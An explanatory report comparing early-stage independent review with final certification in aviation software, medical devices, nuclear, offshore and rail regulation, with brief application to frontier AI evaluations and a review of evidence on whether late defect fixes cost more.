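# When should independent evaluators be involved: during development or after the system is finished?

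## What is the difference between reviewing a system during development and certifying it afterwards?

Makers of dangerous products, such as airliners and medical devices, are rarely the only judges of their safety. Someone outside the team that made the product examines it before it is used, and the maker usually may not sell it until it passes. Some regulators and assessors start with the first design documents, while the builders are still choosing between options, but others see nothing until they receive a finished product and its test results. Companies that train the most capable AI models now face the same choice about when to involve outsiders.

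Timing limits what an independent evaluator can do about a problem. While the design can still change, a reviewer who finds a flaw in how an alarm works can point it out, and the builders can redesign the alarm. Once the product is finished, the evaluator can accept it, reject it, or accept it with restrictions on its use. A rejection may still lead the builders to redesign the product, but they then have to undo work they thought was done.

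### The basic terms

An evaluator is a person or organization outside the team that builds a system who examines whether it is safe enough. A regulator, certification body, government institute or private firm can fill the role. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) similarly defines a third party as anyone external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system.

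Being outside the team is a weak form of independence, though. NASA's *SWE-141*, which requires the agency's most expensive and riskiest missions to submit their software to a separate check, distinguishes three kinds. Technical independence means that the evaluators took no part in building the software. Managerial independence means that they answer to a different chain of command and choose their own scope, methods and schedule. Financial independence means that somebody other than the development organisation controls their budget. A consultant whom the builder pays, and need not hire again, may be technically independent but not financially independent.

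Certification is a formal decision that a system meets stated requirements. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards institute NIST, breaks the process into steps: someone examines the product, someone decides from the evidence whether it meets the requirements, and someone issues a formal statement that it does. A laboratory test covers only the examination, producing evidence on which another person may base a decision. According to *Conformity Assessment Approaches*, a manufacturer may test and inspect its own product, but only a third party can certify it.

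A certificate is only as good as the requirements it is based on. In Carnahan and Phelps's example, a coffee pot could pass a standard that covers the electrical safety of its cord but not its heating element, and still be electrically unsafe. The requirements for a new kind of product may have similar gaps that nobody has noticed.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) lists its four parts: the objective the system must meet, the arguments that the system meets it, the evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which they hold. In the paper's sketch for an AI model, the objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills a thousand people or more below one in ten million. The reader assumes the system is unsafe until the developer persuades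 them otherwise. Listing the good practices the developer followed is not enough, because the safety case has to show that the outcome is safe enough. Critics object that safety cases give false comfort, since a sound one is hard to write and hard to check. Buhl and colleagues concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners believe they do.

### Tests that guide the builders and tests that judge the result

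Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023) observed in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* that the same test can guide the development of an AI system and give assurance about its safety. *Holistic Safety and Responsibility Evaluations of Advanced AI Models* (Weidinger, Barnhart and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by an overlapping group at Google DeepMind, calls tests used for the first purpose development evaluations and those used for the second assurance evaluations.

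Developers use development evaluations to check their work as they build a system. At Google DeepMind, developers could run these tests regularly on checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, to see whether a change had made the model better or worse under a given safety policy. Assurance evaluations take place before the decision to release the model. They cover the most critical safety categories and use prompts that the development team has not seen.

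Keeping test items secret guards against two problems. Test questions can leak into a model's training data, so that it passes because it was trained on the answers. Developers who keep adjusting a system to improve one score also tend to raise the score faster than the quality it is meant to measure. If an evaluator shares the exact test items along with the results, the developers can use them to evaluate the system during development, but the evaluator will need new items for the final judgement.

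An evaluation's purpose doesn't determine its timing. An outsider can run an assurance evaluation halfway through development, and builders can run a development evaluation the day before release. An assurance evaluation also isn't necessarily independent in NASA's sense. Google DeepMind's own safety teams ran the evaluations that the 2024 paper describes, whereas NASA does not accept evaluators from a company associated with the developer. Weidinger and colleagues say that tests during training can do more to shape a model, but later tests measure harm more accurately. Scholars of technology call this tension the Collingridge dilemma.

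Researchers use "assurance" and "audit" in different ways, so knowing what an evaluator saw, and when, is more useful than knowing which word was used. Kim and colleagues use "assurance" for constructive work with the builders throughout a system's life, covering the process as well as the product, which is much broader than a test before release. They contrast it with an "audit", which mostly comes after deployment, examines outcomes and looks for fault, but they acknowledge that other researchers use "audit" for work across a system's whole life.

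### Four degrees of involvement

Outside evaluators may do no more than briefly discuss test plans with the builders, or they may work beside them every day. Most regimes that involve evaluators early still end with a judgement on the finished product. In late review, evaluators make only that final judgement.

| Degree of involvement | What the evaluator sees | What can still change | Who decides |
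|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing in advance what evidence will count | A description of the system and the plan for testing it | The tests, before anyone runs them | The builder chooses the tests; the certifier later judges the results |
| Reviewing at set stages | The documents and results due at each stage | Whatever the builders have not yet committed to | Whoever has authority to start the next phase |
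| Working alongside the builders | Drafts, code and test results as they appear | Almost anything, from week to week | The builders |
| Judging the finished system | The final design, the test results and the safety case | Whether, and on what terms, anyone may use it | The certifier |

An invented example illustrates the difference. A company that makes infusion pumps, the bedside machines that deliver drugs and other fluids to a patient at a controlled rate, is writing software for its next model. One routine ranks the alarms when several go off together. By mistake, it ranks the low-battery warning above the alarm for a blocked line, so when both go off, the blocked-line alarm stays silent. Nobody at the company has noticed. The hazard is ordinary. In its 2014 guidance on infusion pumps, the FDA, the US regulator of medicines and medical devices, names wrongly set alarm priority as a cause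 of software hazards and lists alarm failure among the problems users report most often.

The FDA's *Requests for Feedback and Meetings for Medical Device Submissions* (2025) describes the Pre-Submission, a voluntary scheme that lets companies get feedback before they formally apply. The company describes its device and planned tests and asks specific questions, ideally no more than seven to ten. The FDA answers in writing within 70 days, and the company can also ask for a meeting. The FDA will not review the company's data before the formal application or design its studies. It has found its feedback most effective when companies ask before they carry out the tests, though advice on performance tests may be premature if the company still expects to change the technology. The company can ignore the advice but should explain why in its application.

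Suppose the pump company proposes to test its alarms by triggering each one in turn and recording whether it sounds. The FDA's reviewer replies that the test should also trigger several alarms at once. The reviewer has not read the software and does not know it contains a fault, but the company will find the fault when it runs the revised test.

In staged review, the evaluator examines the work at fixed points, each before the builders commit to the next phase. NASA wants its independent software evaluators in place by Key Decision Point A, when the agency considers whether a project is feasible enough to keep funding, or by the system requirements review if the project has no such point. There is little or no code to inspect at that stage, so the evaluators check whether the requirements are complete, feasible and testable.

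The pump's evaluator reads the requirements and finds a list of alarms but no rule for which one takes priority when two sound together. The person who controls the next phase pauses the project until the company writes the rule. If a programmer later codes the rule incorrectly, the evaluator will not see the error until the next review.

Some evaluators work alongside the builders between milestones. NASA's evaluators attend the milestone reviews, but they also analyse the architecture, detailed design and source code, join technical meetings, give feedback in real time and revise their own plan as the risks change. The FDA has a lighter version for certain new devices. According to the FDA's *TAP Overview*, its advisers hold regular informal meetings with companies, arrange calls on a requested topic within 14 days and give written feedback within 40 days. The FDA's *Total Product Life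 Cycle Advisory Program (TAP)* page listed 115 enrolled devices on March 25, 2026. NASA's evaluators look for defects, while the FDA's advisers help companies foresee obstacles on the way to market.

An evaluator working alongside the pump company reads the alarm routine soon after a programmer writes it, notices the error in the ranking and raises it at the next meeting. The programmer fixes it by swapping two entries in a table. Nobody approves or refuses anything, and the correction depends on the programmer's agreement.

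**Judging the finished system.** To sell the pump in the United States, the company will typically have to show the FDA that it is "substantially equivalent" to a pump already on the market, meaning that it is as safe and effective and raises no different questions of safety and effectiveness. For infusion pumps, the FDA recommends presenting this information as a safety case, which uses arguments to connect claims about the pump to evidence. It advises companies to write the case during development, although it formally judges the case at the end. The agency can clear the pump, refuse it, or put the application on hold and ask for more information. For riskier devices that need full approval, it can also give intermediate answers, such as approval on condition that the company carries out further studies.

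The pump's safety case states that every alarm reaches the nurse, but the company tested only one alarm at a time. A reviewer who notices this puts the application on hold. The company then tests several alarms at once, finds a fault, changes the software and repeats any earlier tests whose results the change has made unreliable. If the reviewer misses the gap, the pump is cleared and hospitals use it with the fault.

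### Advising and deciding

Some evaluators only advise, reporting their findings to the builders or to someone with authority over them, while others can withhold permission. Evaluators can have either role early or late. NASA's software evaluators work from the first requirements onwards and only advise the project and its stakeholders, who make the decisions. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) leaves both roles open for AI, describing the outside auditor's task as providing "a judgement or input to a judgement" about whether it is safe to deploy a model or train a new one.

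The same body may review a system during development and certify it afterwards. Buhl and colleagues describe a process in which the developer writes a safety case, a reviewer checks it and a decision-maker acts on it, and they note that a regulator sometimes does both the reviewing and the deciding. The FDA also advises companies on their plans before it reviews and decides on their applications. It tries to keep these roles separate with rules. Advice in a Pre-Submission does not guarantee a favourable decision, and the advisers in its programme for new devices do not determine which risks are acceptable.

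The separation is incomplete, partly by design. The FDA intends to stand by its Pre-Submission advice unless the company's plans change or an important new issue emerges that bears on safety, effectiveness or another point the agency must decide. Without that commitment, companies would have little reason to ask for advice. But it also means that a reviewer who accepted the pump company's test plan in the spring without considering simultaneous alarms will find it awkward to call the plan inadequate in the autumn.

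## How do regulators and assessors review a system in stages?

In aircraft software, nuclear power, offshore oil and railways, where a failure can kill many people at once, an independent evaluator gets involved before the design is final. The rules differ on how much the evaluator sees and whether the builders must wait for an answer. Aviation reviewers may visit a software team several times during development. The operator of a new oil platform only has to notify the regulator of the design early enough for the reply to be useful.

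### Airborne software

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves software as part of the aircraft or equipment that contains it. Developers typically follow DO-178, a standard from the aviation body RTCA, which sets objectives for how a company plans, writes and tests its software. The standard grades software from level D to level A, the most critical, and developers must meet more objectives at higher levels.

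Someone who runs a finished program learns little about how carefully its developers worked. They cannot tell, for example, whether anybody checked the requirements before programmers wrote code to meet them. The FAA therefore wanted its reviewers to start early and come back during the project. Its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2011), an order to agency staff, described four reviews, or "stages of involvement".

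The planning review takes place once the developer has finished its initial plans, checked them internally and put them under version control. The documents include a certification plan, separate plans for development, testing, version control and quality assurance, and the standards that programmers must follow. There is no product to test yet, so reviewers ask whether a team that followed these plans would meet every objective that applies, and whether the developer has assigned the software the right level. A developer that treats level B software as level C will leave out work that the FAA later expects to see.

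**Development.** Reviewers return once the developer has written and reviewed at least half of the requirements, design and code. They judge all the work so far from a representative sample. For example, they might pick one requirement for the whole system, such as a warning to the pilots when cabin pressure drops, and trace it through the software requirements and the design to the source code. A gap suggests that the developer has strayed from its own process and may have done so elsewhere. Reviewers also look at problem reports and quality assurance records. If part of a plan has proved unworkable, the developer and the FAA can agree to change it and record the change.

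**Verification.** Once at least half of the testing data is ready, reviewers follow the same chain further, from the code to the test cases and their results. They check that the tests will cover every requirement and how much of the code the tests run, since a test can't reveal a fault in code it never runs. The developer must also have documented the test environment.

**Final certification.** The last review takes place after the developer has built the final version and finished testing it. All the project's documents should be available, but reviewers concentrate on the test results, the outstanding problem reports, an index that identifies the exact version of the software, and a summary of the work. They check the final product against every objective.

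If the two middle reviews are held at about the halfway mark, reviewers have enough work to sample and the developer can still change how it does the rest. The developer may also have to revisit the half it has finished. Acting on a planning review takes less work, but at that stage reviewers can judge only what the developer intends to do.

Reviewers sort what they notice into findings and observations. A finding means the developer hasn't shown that it meets one or more objectives, and it must fix this before the FAA approves the software. An observation is a suggestion for improving the developer's process, which can wait until after approval. Reviewers present both at the end of the visit, and the developer can respond then or several days later. Within six weeks, the FAA sends the developer a report listing the actions it must take. For each unmet objective, reviewers must record what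 the developer did and why it fell short, in enough detail for someone else to reconstruct their reasoning. The FAA writes up harder technical questions as issue papers, which the two sides must resolve before certification. The 2011 order doesn't require the developer to stop work in the meantime, so a team can begin the next phase with findings open, at the risk of building on something it will have to redo.

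The FAA can delegate reviews to designated engineering representatives, specialists whom it authorises to act on its behalf and who may work directly for the software developer. A reviewer employed by the developer can know the project far better than a visitor from the FAA, but would fail NASA's tests of managerial and financial independence.

Even in 2011, the FAA did not require four reviews for every project. Staff scored each project on factors such as the developer's experience with DO-178, its openness, its past software problems and the novelty of the design. Level A projects always received high or medium FAA involvement, depending on the score, while level D projects normally received low involvement.

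The FAA later dropped the fixed scheme in its *Software Approval Guidelines* (2017), which removed the description of the four reviews "to allow flexibility in conducting software reviews". Under the FAA's *Software Approval Guidelines* (2018), the scope and number of reviews, "if any", depend on factors such as the software's level, its novelty and the applicant's experience. Staff should still decide as early as possible how closely they will be involved.

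### How Europe's aviation regulator decides where to look

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) chooses its level of involvement for each part of a project. Under the rules and guidance in EASA's *21.B.70 Certification specifications*, the applicant divides its evidence into groups that EASA can assess separately and proposes how closely the agency should check each one. EASA reviews the proposal and decides in three steps.

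EASA first estimates how likely it is that the applicant has missed a requirement without anyone noticing. This depends on whether the work is novel or complex and how well the company has performed before. Technology counts as novel if the applicant is using it for the first time, even if its competitors have used it for years. EASA then asks whether such a mistake would be critical, for instance because it could contribute to a catastrophic failure or because it affects the displays and alerts that pilots rely on. Together, the two answers give a risk class from 1 to 4, which guides how much EASA checks.

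For software, EASA (2024) ties the risk classes to audits that closely resemble the FAA's four stages.

| Risk class | What EASA generally checks | Software audits |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None of the applicant's evidence | None |
| 2 | A small part of the data and few tests, if any | Planning and final audits, both from the auditor's desk |
| 3 | Much of the data and some tests | One on-site audit as well |
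| 4 | Much of the data, many tests and the detailed interpretation of results | Typically two on-site audits as well, and more if an audit fails |

Suppose a company with a middling record proposes a cockpit alerting system that is both novel and complex. A mistake would be critical because the system affects what pilots see and hear. EASA rates an unnoticed mistake as highly likely and puts the system in class 4. If a company with a strong record proposes the same system, EASA puts it in class 3. If the second company instead proposes an item that is neither novel nor complex, EASA puts it in class 1 and checks none of the evidence for it, even though a mistake could still be critical.

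The scheme therefore relies heavily on the company's record and on somebody recognising what is new. The applicant makes the first proposal and has an obvious interest in light scrutiny. To limit the danger, EASA treats a company with an unknown record like one with a poor record. If nobody can yet tell whether an item is complex, the applicant and EASA should assume that it is. EASA is always involved in certain items, such as a new flight manual, and it samples project files when it inspects companies. It may also ask for any compliance data, whatever the risk class.

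The 2024 memorandum calls for EASA to be involved early in the design of cockpit displays and controls, so that potential problems are found during the design process. Technical disciplines may move at different paces, so EASA can settle its involvement in one area before another.

EASA also fixes which requirements the aircraft must meet, normally the certification specifications in force on the date of the application. If a novel feature falls outside them, the agency can write special conditions for it, which helps close the kind of gap that Carnahan and Phelps illustrated with the coffee pot. An applicant can choose to meet a later specification, but must then also meet any others directly related to it. If the application expires and the company wants an extension, EASA may move the date and revise the requirements.

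The risk class can change during the project. The applicant must report any difficulty that could affect it, and EASA then reconsiders how much it needs to check.

### Britain's Generic Design Assessment for nuclear reactors

A company that wants to sell a new type of reactor in Britain can have the design assessed before anyone has chosen a site. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges its safety and security. The Environment Agency's *New nuclear power plants* (2023) explains that the agency and, for Wales, Natural Resources Wales assess environmental protection. The regulators created the process after a government energy review in 2006 and began assessing the first designs in 2007.

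According to ONR's *Guidance to Requesting Parties on the Generic Design Assessment (GDA) process* (2024), regulators have the most useful influence before anyone starts building the plant or manufacturing expensive parts. Vendors can change the design more easily at that stage, as EDF and Areva did with the control systems of their EPR reactor. The assessment is voluntary, though ONR expects most vendors to ask for it. The government decides whether to request an assessment, but the regulators alone decide whether to carry it out and whether to continue. The vendor pays ONR's costs.

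The assessment has three steps, and ONR examines the design in more detail at each:

- Step 1 takes about 12 months. ONR and the vendor agree the scope and timetable, ONR gets to know the design, and the vendor identifies where its documents fall short of British expectations and how it will close the gaps.
- Step 2 takes about another 12 months. ONR examines the main arguments of the safety and security cases, looking for "showstoppers" that could rule out the design in Britain.
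- Step 3 takes about 24 months. ONR examines the cases in detail, sampling the evidence rather than checking all of it. A full assessment typically covers 22 topics, among them structural integrity, human factors and the management of spent fuel.

These times assume that the vendor delivers good documents on schedule. The four assessments that ONR lists as complete took about as long or longer. The EPR assessment ran from 2007 to 2012, and the Westinghouse AP1000 assessment from 2007 to 2017, including a pause of several years. The assessment of the UK version of the Hitachi-GE boiling water reactor ran from 2013 to 2017, and that of the Chinese-designed HPR1000 from 2017 to 2022. Vendors withdrew two other first-round designs before their assessments were complete.

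In a newer example of a single step, the regulators began Step 1 for the Rolls-Royce small modular reactor on April 3, 2022, and the Environment Agency published *GDA Step 1 of the Rolls-Royce SMR* (2023) exactly a year later. Vendors are still submitting designs. TerraPower's sodium-cooled Natrium reactor entered the process in June 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *TerraPower’s Natrium reactor begins UK GDA process* (2026). In September the government told regulators to start assessing a gas-cooled reactor from X-energy, according to World Nuclear News' *UK regulators to begin Xe-100 design assessment* (2026).

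A vendor that successfully completes all three steps for a whole plant receives a Design Acceptance Confirmation from ONR and an equivalent Statement of Design Acceptability from the Environment Agency. These documents do not permit construction. The plant's future operator still needs a nuclear site licence and environmental permits, but it can reuse the safety case and the regulators' conclusions.

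Some safety or security concerns may remain after Step 3. ONR calls these "GDA issues" and agrees a timetable with the vendor for resolving them, though it wants such extensions to be rare. If ONR is largely satisfied apart from these issues, it can issue an interim confirmation, and it withholds the full one until the vendor has resolved them. The future operator must deal with lesser matters, including many that depend on the site or the exact equipment, during licensing and construction.

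An ONR assessment can also come too early. ONR may accept a conceptual design for a full plant, but only for Steps 1 and 2, after which the vendor receives a statement of ONR's position instead of a confirmation. It will not assess a single safety system separately from the plant around it, because it could not reach a balanced judgement. It wants a design to be mature enough that ONR doesn't become part of the vendor's design process and end up judging decisions it helped to make.

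Members of the public can also send comments throughout the assessment, until about four months before the regulators publish their statements or decisions, according to the Environment Agency's *New nuclear power stations* (2025). In Step 3, the agency consults on its preliminary findings if the scope is wide enough for it to consider accepting the design.

### Design notifications for offshore oil and gas

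Britain's offshore regulator reviews a new platform much more briefly while the design can still change. *The Offshore Installations (Offshore Safety Directive) (Safety Case etc.) Regulations 2015* (2015) require the operator of a planned oil or gas production installation to send a design notification to the Offshore Major Accident Regulator. The notification describes the design and the major accidents it must guard against.

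The British regulations require the operator to notify the regulator early enough to take its comments into account in both the design and the safety case, rather than a fixed number of months ahead. The notification must come before the operator sends its field development plan to the authority that oversees extraction. An operator that has already ordered the steel for a platform could meet a fixed deadline and still be unable to act on the comments, but under the British rule its notification would be too late. The drawback is that the operator has to judge what counts as early enough.

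The regulator comments on the notification but does not have to approve it. It can stop the project only later, because nobody may operate the installation until the regulator has accepted its safety case. An operator could therefore continue with a concept the regulator had criticised, but would risk a refusal once the platform was built.

The duty to consult continues after the regulator accepts the safety case. According to Oil and Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*, an operator planning a change that materially alters the case must submit a revised version, which the regulator must accept before the change takes effect. The same applies before an operator dismantles a fixed installation. If a company converts another type of installation, such as a drilling rig, into a production platform, the process starts again with a design notification. An operator that moves a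 production platform to a new location must send a relocation notification.

### The independent assessor on the railways

Under European railway law, the company that wants to make a change brings in the independent assessor. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 402/2013* (2013) applies to changes to the railway system, such as new signalling, and Britain has kept a version of it. The company, which the regulation calls the proposer, first decides whether the change is significant for safety by considering how bad a failure could be, how novel and complex the change is, and how hard it would be to monitor or reverse. The regulation requires an independent assessor only for significant changes.

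Unless the law already designates an assessor, the proposer must appoint one "at the earliest appropriate stage of the risk assessment process". Before writing its report, the assessor studies the proposer's documents until it thoroughly understands the change, and assesses the processes for managing safety and quality during design and implementation, including whether the project team is following them. At this stage it also judges whether the proposer has applied the risk management process suitably and whether the results are sound. It does not carry out the risk assessment for the proposer.

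Suppose a company is designing automatic barriers for a level crossing, and its list of hazards leaves out a second train that arrives just after the first. An assessor who sees the list early can point out the omission while engineers are still writing the safety requirements. If the company appoints the assessor after it has designed the barriers, correcting the omission may require redesigning and retesting them. People can disagree about what "earliest appropriate" means, and the proposer appoints the assessor.

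The assessor gives its final report to the proposer, which decides how to act on it and must explain any disagreement in writing. The proposer then declares in writing that it has controlled all the hazards it identified, and their risks, to an acceptable level. The assessor's role is therefore advisory, much like that of NASA's software evaluators. Some railway projects also need authorisation from a public authority, which can take the assessor's report into account.

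### What each scheme settles, and when

| Scheme | What it fixes early | What it leaves to the final decision | If the design changes after a stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| FAA software reviews, as described in 2011 | The plans, the software's level and how closely the FAA will look | Whether the final version meets every objective | The developer and the FAA record any agreed changes to the plans, and the final review covers the finished version |
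| EASA level of involvement | The requirements that apply, and which evidence EASA will check itself | Whether the design meets the requirements | The applicant updates its programme and reports anything that could alter the risk, and EASA reconsiders how much to check |
| Generic Design Assessment | The scope and timetable, then whether there are any showstoppers | Whether to accept the design; site licensing comes separately | The acceptance covers a recorded version of the design, and the vendor or future operator must justify later changes to ONR |
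| Offshore design notification | Nothing binding, though the operator learns the regulator's concerns | Whether to accept the safety case, without which nobody may operate the platform | The regulator must accept a revised safety case before a material change takes effect |
| Railway independent assessor | Who the assessor is, and which change it will assess | The assessor's report and the proposer's declaration that it has controlled the risks | The proposer reassesses the risks, and the assessor considers the new results before it reports |

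## Does a safety problem cost more to fix when it is found late?

The case for staged review is partly economic. A fault costs little to correct while it exists only on paper, and more once people have built other things on top of it. Many engineers quantify the difference, usually by claiming that the cost of a fix multiplies with each phase of development, until a mistake that would have taken an hour to correct at the start takes a hundred hours after delivery.

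The reason late fixes can cost more is easiest to see in software. A project usually begins with requirements, which state what the system must do, and moves on to design, coding and several rounds of testing. If one sentence in the requirements is wrong, programmers may write hundreds of lines of code that follow it, and testers may write dozens of tests that check for the wrong behaviour. Whoever corrects the sentence a year later also has to correct the code and tests. Researchers disagree about how much this adds to the cost and whether it happens on most projects or only some.

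### Boehm's curve

Barry Boehm, an engineer at the defence contractor TRW, reported in 1976 that software mistakes cost more to fix the later they are found. He published the best-known chart of this effect in a 1981 textbook, *Software Engineering Economics*, using figures from large software projects at TRW, IBM, the telephone company GTE and Bell Labs. In a common summary of his data, a requirements mistake that costs 1 unit to fix during the requirements phase costs 5 during design, 10 during coding and 50 during testing. On his curve for large projects, the cost rises about a hundredfold before the customer receives the software.

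In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), Menzies, Nichols and colleagues examined the original papers. The four companies' data points were never published, so nobody can reanalyse them. For GTE and TRW, Menzies and colleagues could not tell whether "cost" meant hours of work or money.

Boehm was more careful about the claim than many people who repeated it. His 1981 chart has a second, flatter line for small projects. In *Software Defect Reduction Top 10 List* (2001), Boehm and Basili wrote that a fix after delivery is "often" 100 times more expensive than one during requirements and design, and explained that they had added "often" on purpose. For small systems that are not critical, they put the ratio at about 5 to 1. They thought good architecture could reduce the ratio even for large critical systems by keeping each fix inside one small module. Their example was a system with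 a million lines of code, which Menzies and colleagues describe as a safety-critical missile defence project on which the cost of fixes rose only slowly through coding and testing.

### NASA's three estimates

Stecklein, Dabney and colleagues (2004), in *Error Cost Escalation Through the Project Life Cycle*, estimated the cost of late fixes for systems that combine hardware and software, such as a large spacecraft or a military aircraft, rather than for software alone. The team, from NASA, its contractors and a university, used three methods to calculate the cost ratios. A blog post by the company iSYSTEM, *How much do embedded systems development errors actually cost?*, reproduces the results for each method.

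| Phase in which someone finds the requirements error | Costs of each phase of a finished project | Hardware errors on an aircraft project | Model of a hypothetical satellite |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Design | 8 | 3–4 | 4 |
| Build | 16 | 13–16 | 7 |
| Test | 21 | 61–78 | 28 |
| Operations | 29 | 157–186 | 1,615 |

All three columns rise, but at very different rates. The team derived the correction costs in the first column from what each phase of a completed project had cost, which produced a roughly straight line. The aircraft column covers twenty years of development and counts only hardware errors. The satellite was hypothetical, and its costs are estimates that the team fed into a computer model. Its ratio of 1,615 applies to a satellite in orbit, where repairs are rarely possible, and is the source of the thousandfold increase that people quote from NASA.

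Stecklein and colleagues also cited nine sets of ratios from earlier work as support. Menzies and colleagues checked them and found that only Boehm's came from real project data. Four were fictitious examples, one was a pen-and-paper exercise, one was extrapolated from defect counts on a single project, and the other two had no traceable data.

### How old figures came to look like new ones

*Degrees of intellectual dishonesty* (Morendil, 2016) traces another popular set of ratios through decades of citations. Morendil is the online name of Laurent Bossavit, who wrote a book about weakly supported beliefs in software engineering. In the ratios, which appear in a standard textbook by Roger Pressman first published in 1982, a fix that costs 1 unit during design costs 6.5 just before testing, 15 during testing and 67 after release. Later editions changed the last figure to "between 60 and 100"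 without explaining why. Pressman took the ratios from course notes from the IBM Systems Sciences Institute. According to *Rubric*, a research note on the ratios, the institute was a training programme for IBM employees, and any project data behind its notes must date from 1981 or earlier.

Later authors stopped citing the textbook and credited the numbers to IBM research. In the worst case Bossavit found, a 2014 conference paper credited IBM researchers with a 2009 estimate of 200 to 1. It cited an IBM white paper, which had taken its data from a 1988 article by Boehm and a colleague at TRW. The conference paper also quoted Boehm for a ratio of 100 to 1, so its readers saw what looked like two independent estimates when both led back to Boehm.

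A badly cited claim can still be true. One reader, who had worked at the British computer maker ICL, told Bossavit that he had once had internal company reports, including IBM's, with figures of the same order as Pressman's. Bossavit offered to correct his writing if he could see the reports. Morgan (2018), in *Bossavit's Leprechauns book*, a message to a mailing list on system safety, objected that "Not true and not proven are not synonymous", and that properly controlled trials in software engineering are difficult and expensive. Chip designers have a similar rule that a bug costs ten times more at each stage. Albin, in *The Cost of SoC Bugs*, found no public study behind that ratio, though he thought the upward trend resembled what happens on real projects.

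### What 171 software projects showed

Menzies and colleagues therefore looked for the effect in recent data. They used 171 commercial software projects from 2006 to 2014, all run under the Team Software Process, a method in which developers plan their own work, inspect it carefully and log their time. Developers recorded the phases in which they introduced and removed each defect. The researchers divided the total time spent on a checking task, such as an inspection or a test, by the number of defects found. The time per defect covers discovering the fault, preparing the fix and confirming that it works.

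The table gives the median minutes per defect. In a unit test, developers check one piece of the program alone. An integration test checks that the pieces work together, and a system test covers the whole program.

| Phase that produced the mistake | Review in the same phase | Unit test | Integration test | System test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | 13 | 10 | 33 | 24 |
| Design | 11 | 11 | 17 | 13 |
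| Code | 10 | 12 | 14 | 13 |

Mistakes in the requirements took about 1.8 times as long to fix in system testing as in the first review, far less than 50 times. The 90th percentile fix time for these mistakes also rose, from 42 minutes to 126. The researchers tested whether fix times differed between earlier and later phases, ignoring trivially small differences, and found one significant increase. Mistakes from the planning phase took 24 minutes to fix in unit testing, compared with 8 in a review of the requirements.

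Their way of measuring should, if anything, have exaggerated the effect. Running a large set of tests takes time even when it finds few defects, so dividing the time by the number of defects makes each late one seem to take longer to fix. Albin cites the software economist Capers Jones, who argued that this arithmetic accounts for some of the apparent rise in cost per defect.

The result is still weaker evidence against a modest increase than against a huge one. For requirements mistakes that survived until system testing, the median fix took 24 minutes, but the middle half of fix times spanned 108 minutes. With so much variation, a real doubling in fix time could easily fail to reach statistical significance. Menzies and colleagues also defined the effect strictly, as a fix in one phase taking longer than the fixes in all the earlier phases put together.

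*Increase in defect fixing costs with distance from original mistake* (2021), a Shape of Code blog post about 7,000 defects from one project, describes a modest increase in fix time for defects found later. The time to fix a defect rose roughly with the square root of the number of phases between the mistake and its discovery, so a defect that lasted four phases took about twice as long to fix as one that lasted a single phase.

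### Why the answers differ

Part of the disagreement is about fixes made after delivery. Boehm and Basili place their factor of 100 there, but Menzies and colleagues had no data from that stage in their study. They replied that earlier authors had reported steep cost increases well before delivery, which should have shown up in the study's data. That is a fair answer to Boehm's chart, but it doesn't help much in estimating the cost of recalling a product.

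The projects were also small, with a median of six people, 61 days and about 4,200 lines of code. On a project that size, the person who wrote the faulty requirement may sit next to the person who finds the problem. Menzies and colleagues accept that late fixes may still cost more in very large or complex systems. But size alone does not determine the cost, because a large system with a good architecture can be cheap to change.

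Software has also become easier to change since the 1970s, when programmers worked with punched cards. Menzies and colleagues mention that Facebook was releasing a new version of its 1.5-gigabyte program every day, in about half an hour. Aircraft makers can't replace a wing that quickly. In *Relative impact of early versus late design decisions in systems development*, Tan, Otto and Wood (2017) studied two drone programmes at one aerospace company and found results much closer to the traditional claim. They used change requests, failure reports and interviews with engineers to trace 58 design faults back to the decisions that caused them. A fault from the concept phase took about 13 times as many rework activities if nobody noticed it until after the whole system had been tested.

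Tan and colleagues counted activities rather than hours, and looked at one company, so the exact figure may not apply elsewhere. Their data on when the faults arose may be more useful. Of the 58 faults, 32 began before the company had settled the basic concept, but it had caught only 8 by then. Another 24 were found only after the drones were in service. These took less rework than faults found in testing, because the company usually left the fault alone, relaxed the requirement and changed how people operated the drone. A small amount of rework on a late fault can therefore mean that nobody fixed it.

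Regulation could also make late fixes more expensive, since a company that changes a finished design may have to repeat tests and apply for approval again. In 2006 Airbus discovered during final assembly that the wiring of its A380 airliner did not fit, after design teams had used incompatible versions of their software. Tan and colleagues attribute 18.5% of the programme's total cost to this fault, including compensation for late deliveries, production rework and recertification. However, they picked the A380 from well-publicised failures, which are bound to be expensive. Menzies and colleagues had too few aviation and medical-device projects in their data to analyse separately, so the effect of regulation on the cost of software fixes is still uncertain.

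The last difference is in how people worked. The teams that Menzies and colleagues studied removed 44% of their defects before coding began, and may have avoided expensive late fixes by catching the mistakes that would have caused them. Two of the four researchers disclosed that they worked for the institute that developed the Team Software Process. The researchers think some combination of better tools and better process reduced the extra cost of late fixes, though they had no comparison group to test this. If they are right, their results are a poor argument for skipping early review, because every project in the data had plenty of it. But the reviewers were the developers themselves and their colleagues, so the study cannot show whether outsiders would have added anything.

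### When does early review pay for itself?

A builder deciding whether to pay for an early review needs more than the ratio between late and early costs. It also matters how likely a serious fault is, and how likely the reviewer is to notice it. A simple model puts these together. Early review pays if

p × d × (L − E) > r

where p is the chance that the design contains a serious fault, d is the chance that early review finds it, E is the cost of fixing it early, L is the cost of fixing it late, and r is the cost of the review.

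The formula comes from comparing the builder's expected costs with and without early review. Without it, the builder expects to pay p × L, because any fault is found late. With it, the builder always pays r and, if there is a fault, also pays E when the reviewer catches it or L when the reviewer misses it. The expected saving from early review is therefore p × d × (L − E) − r, and the review is worth buying when that is above zero.

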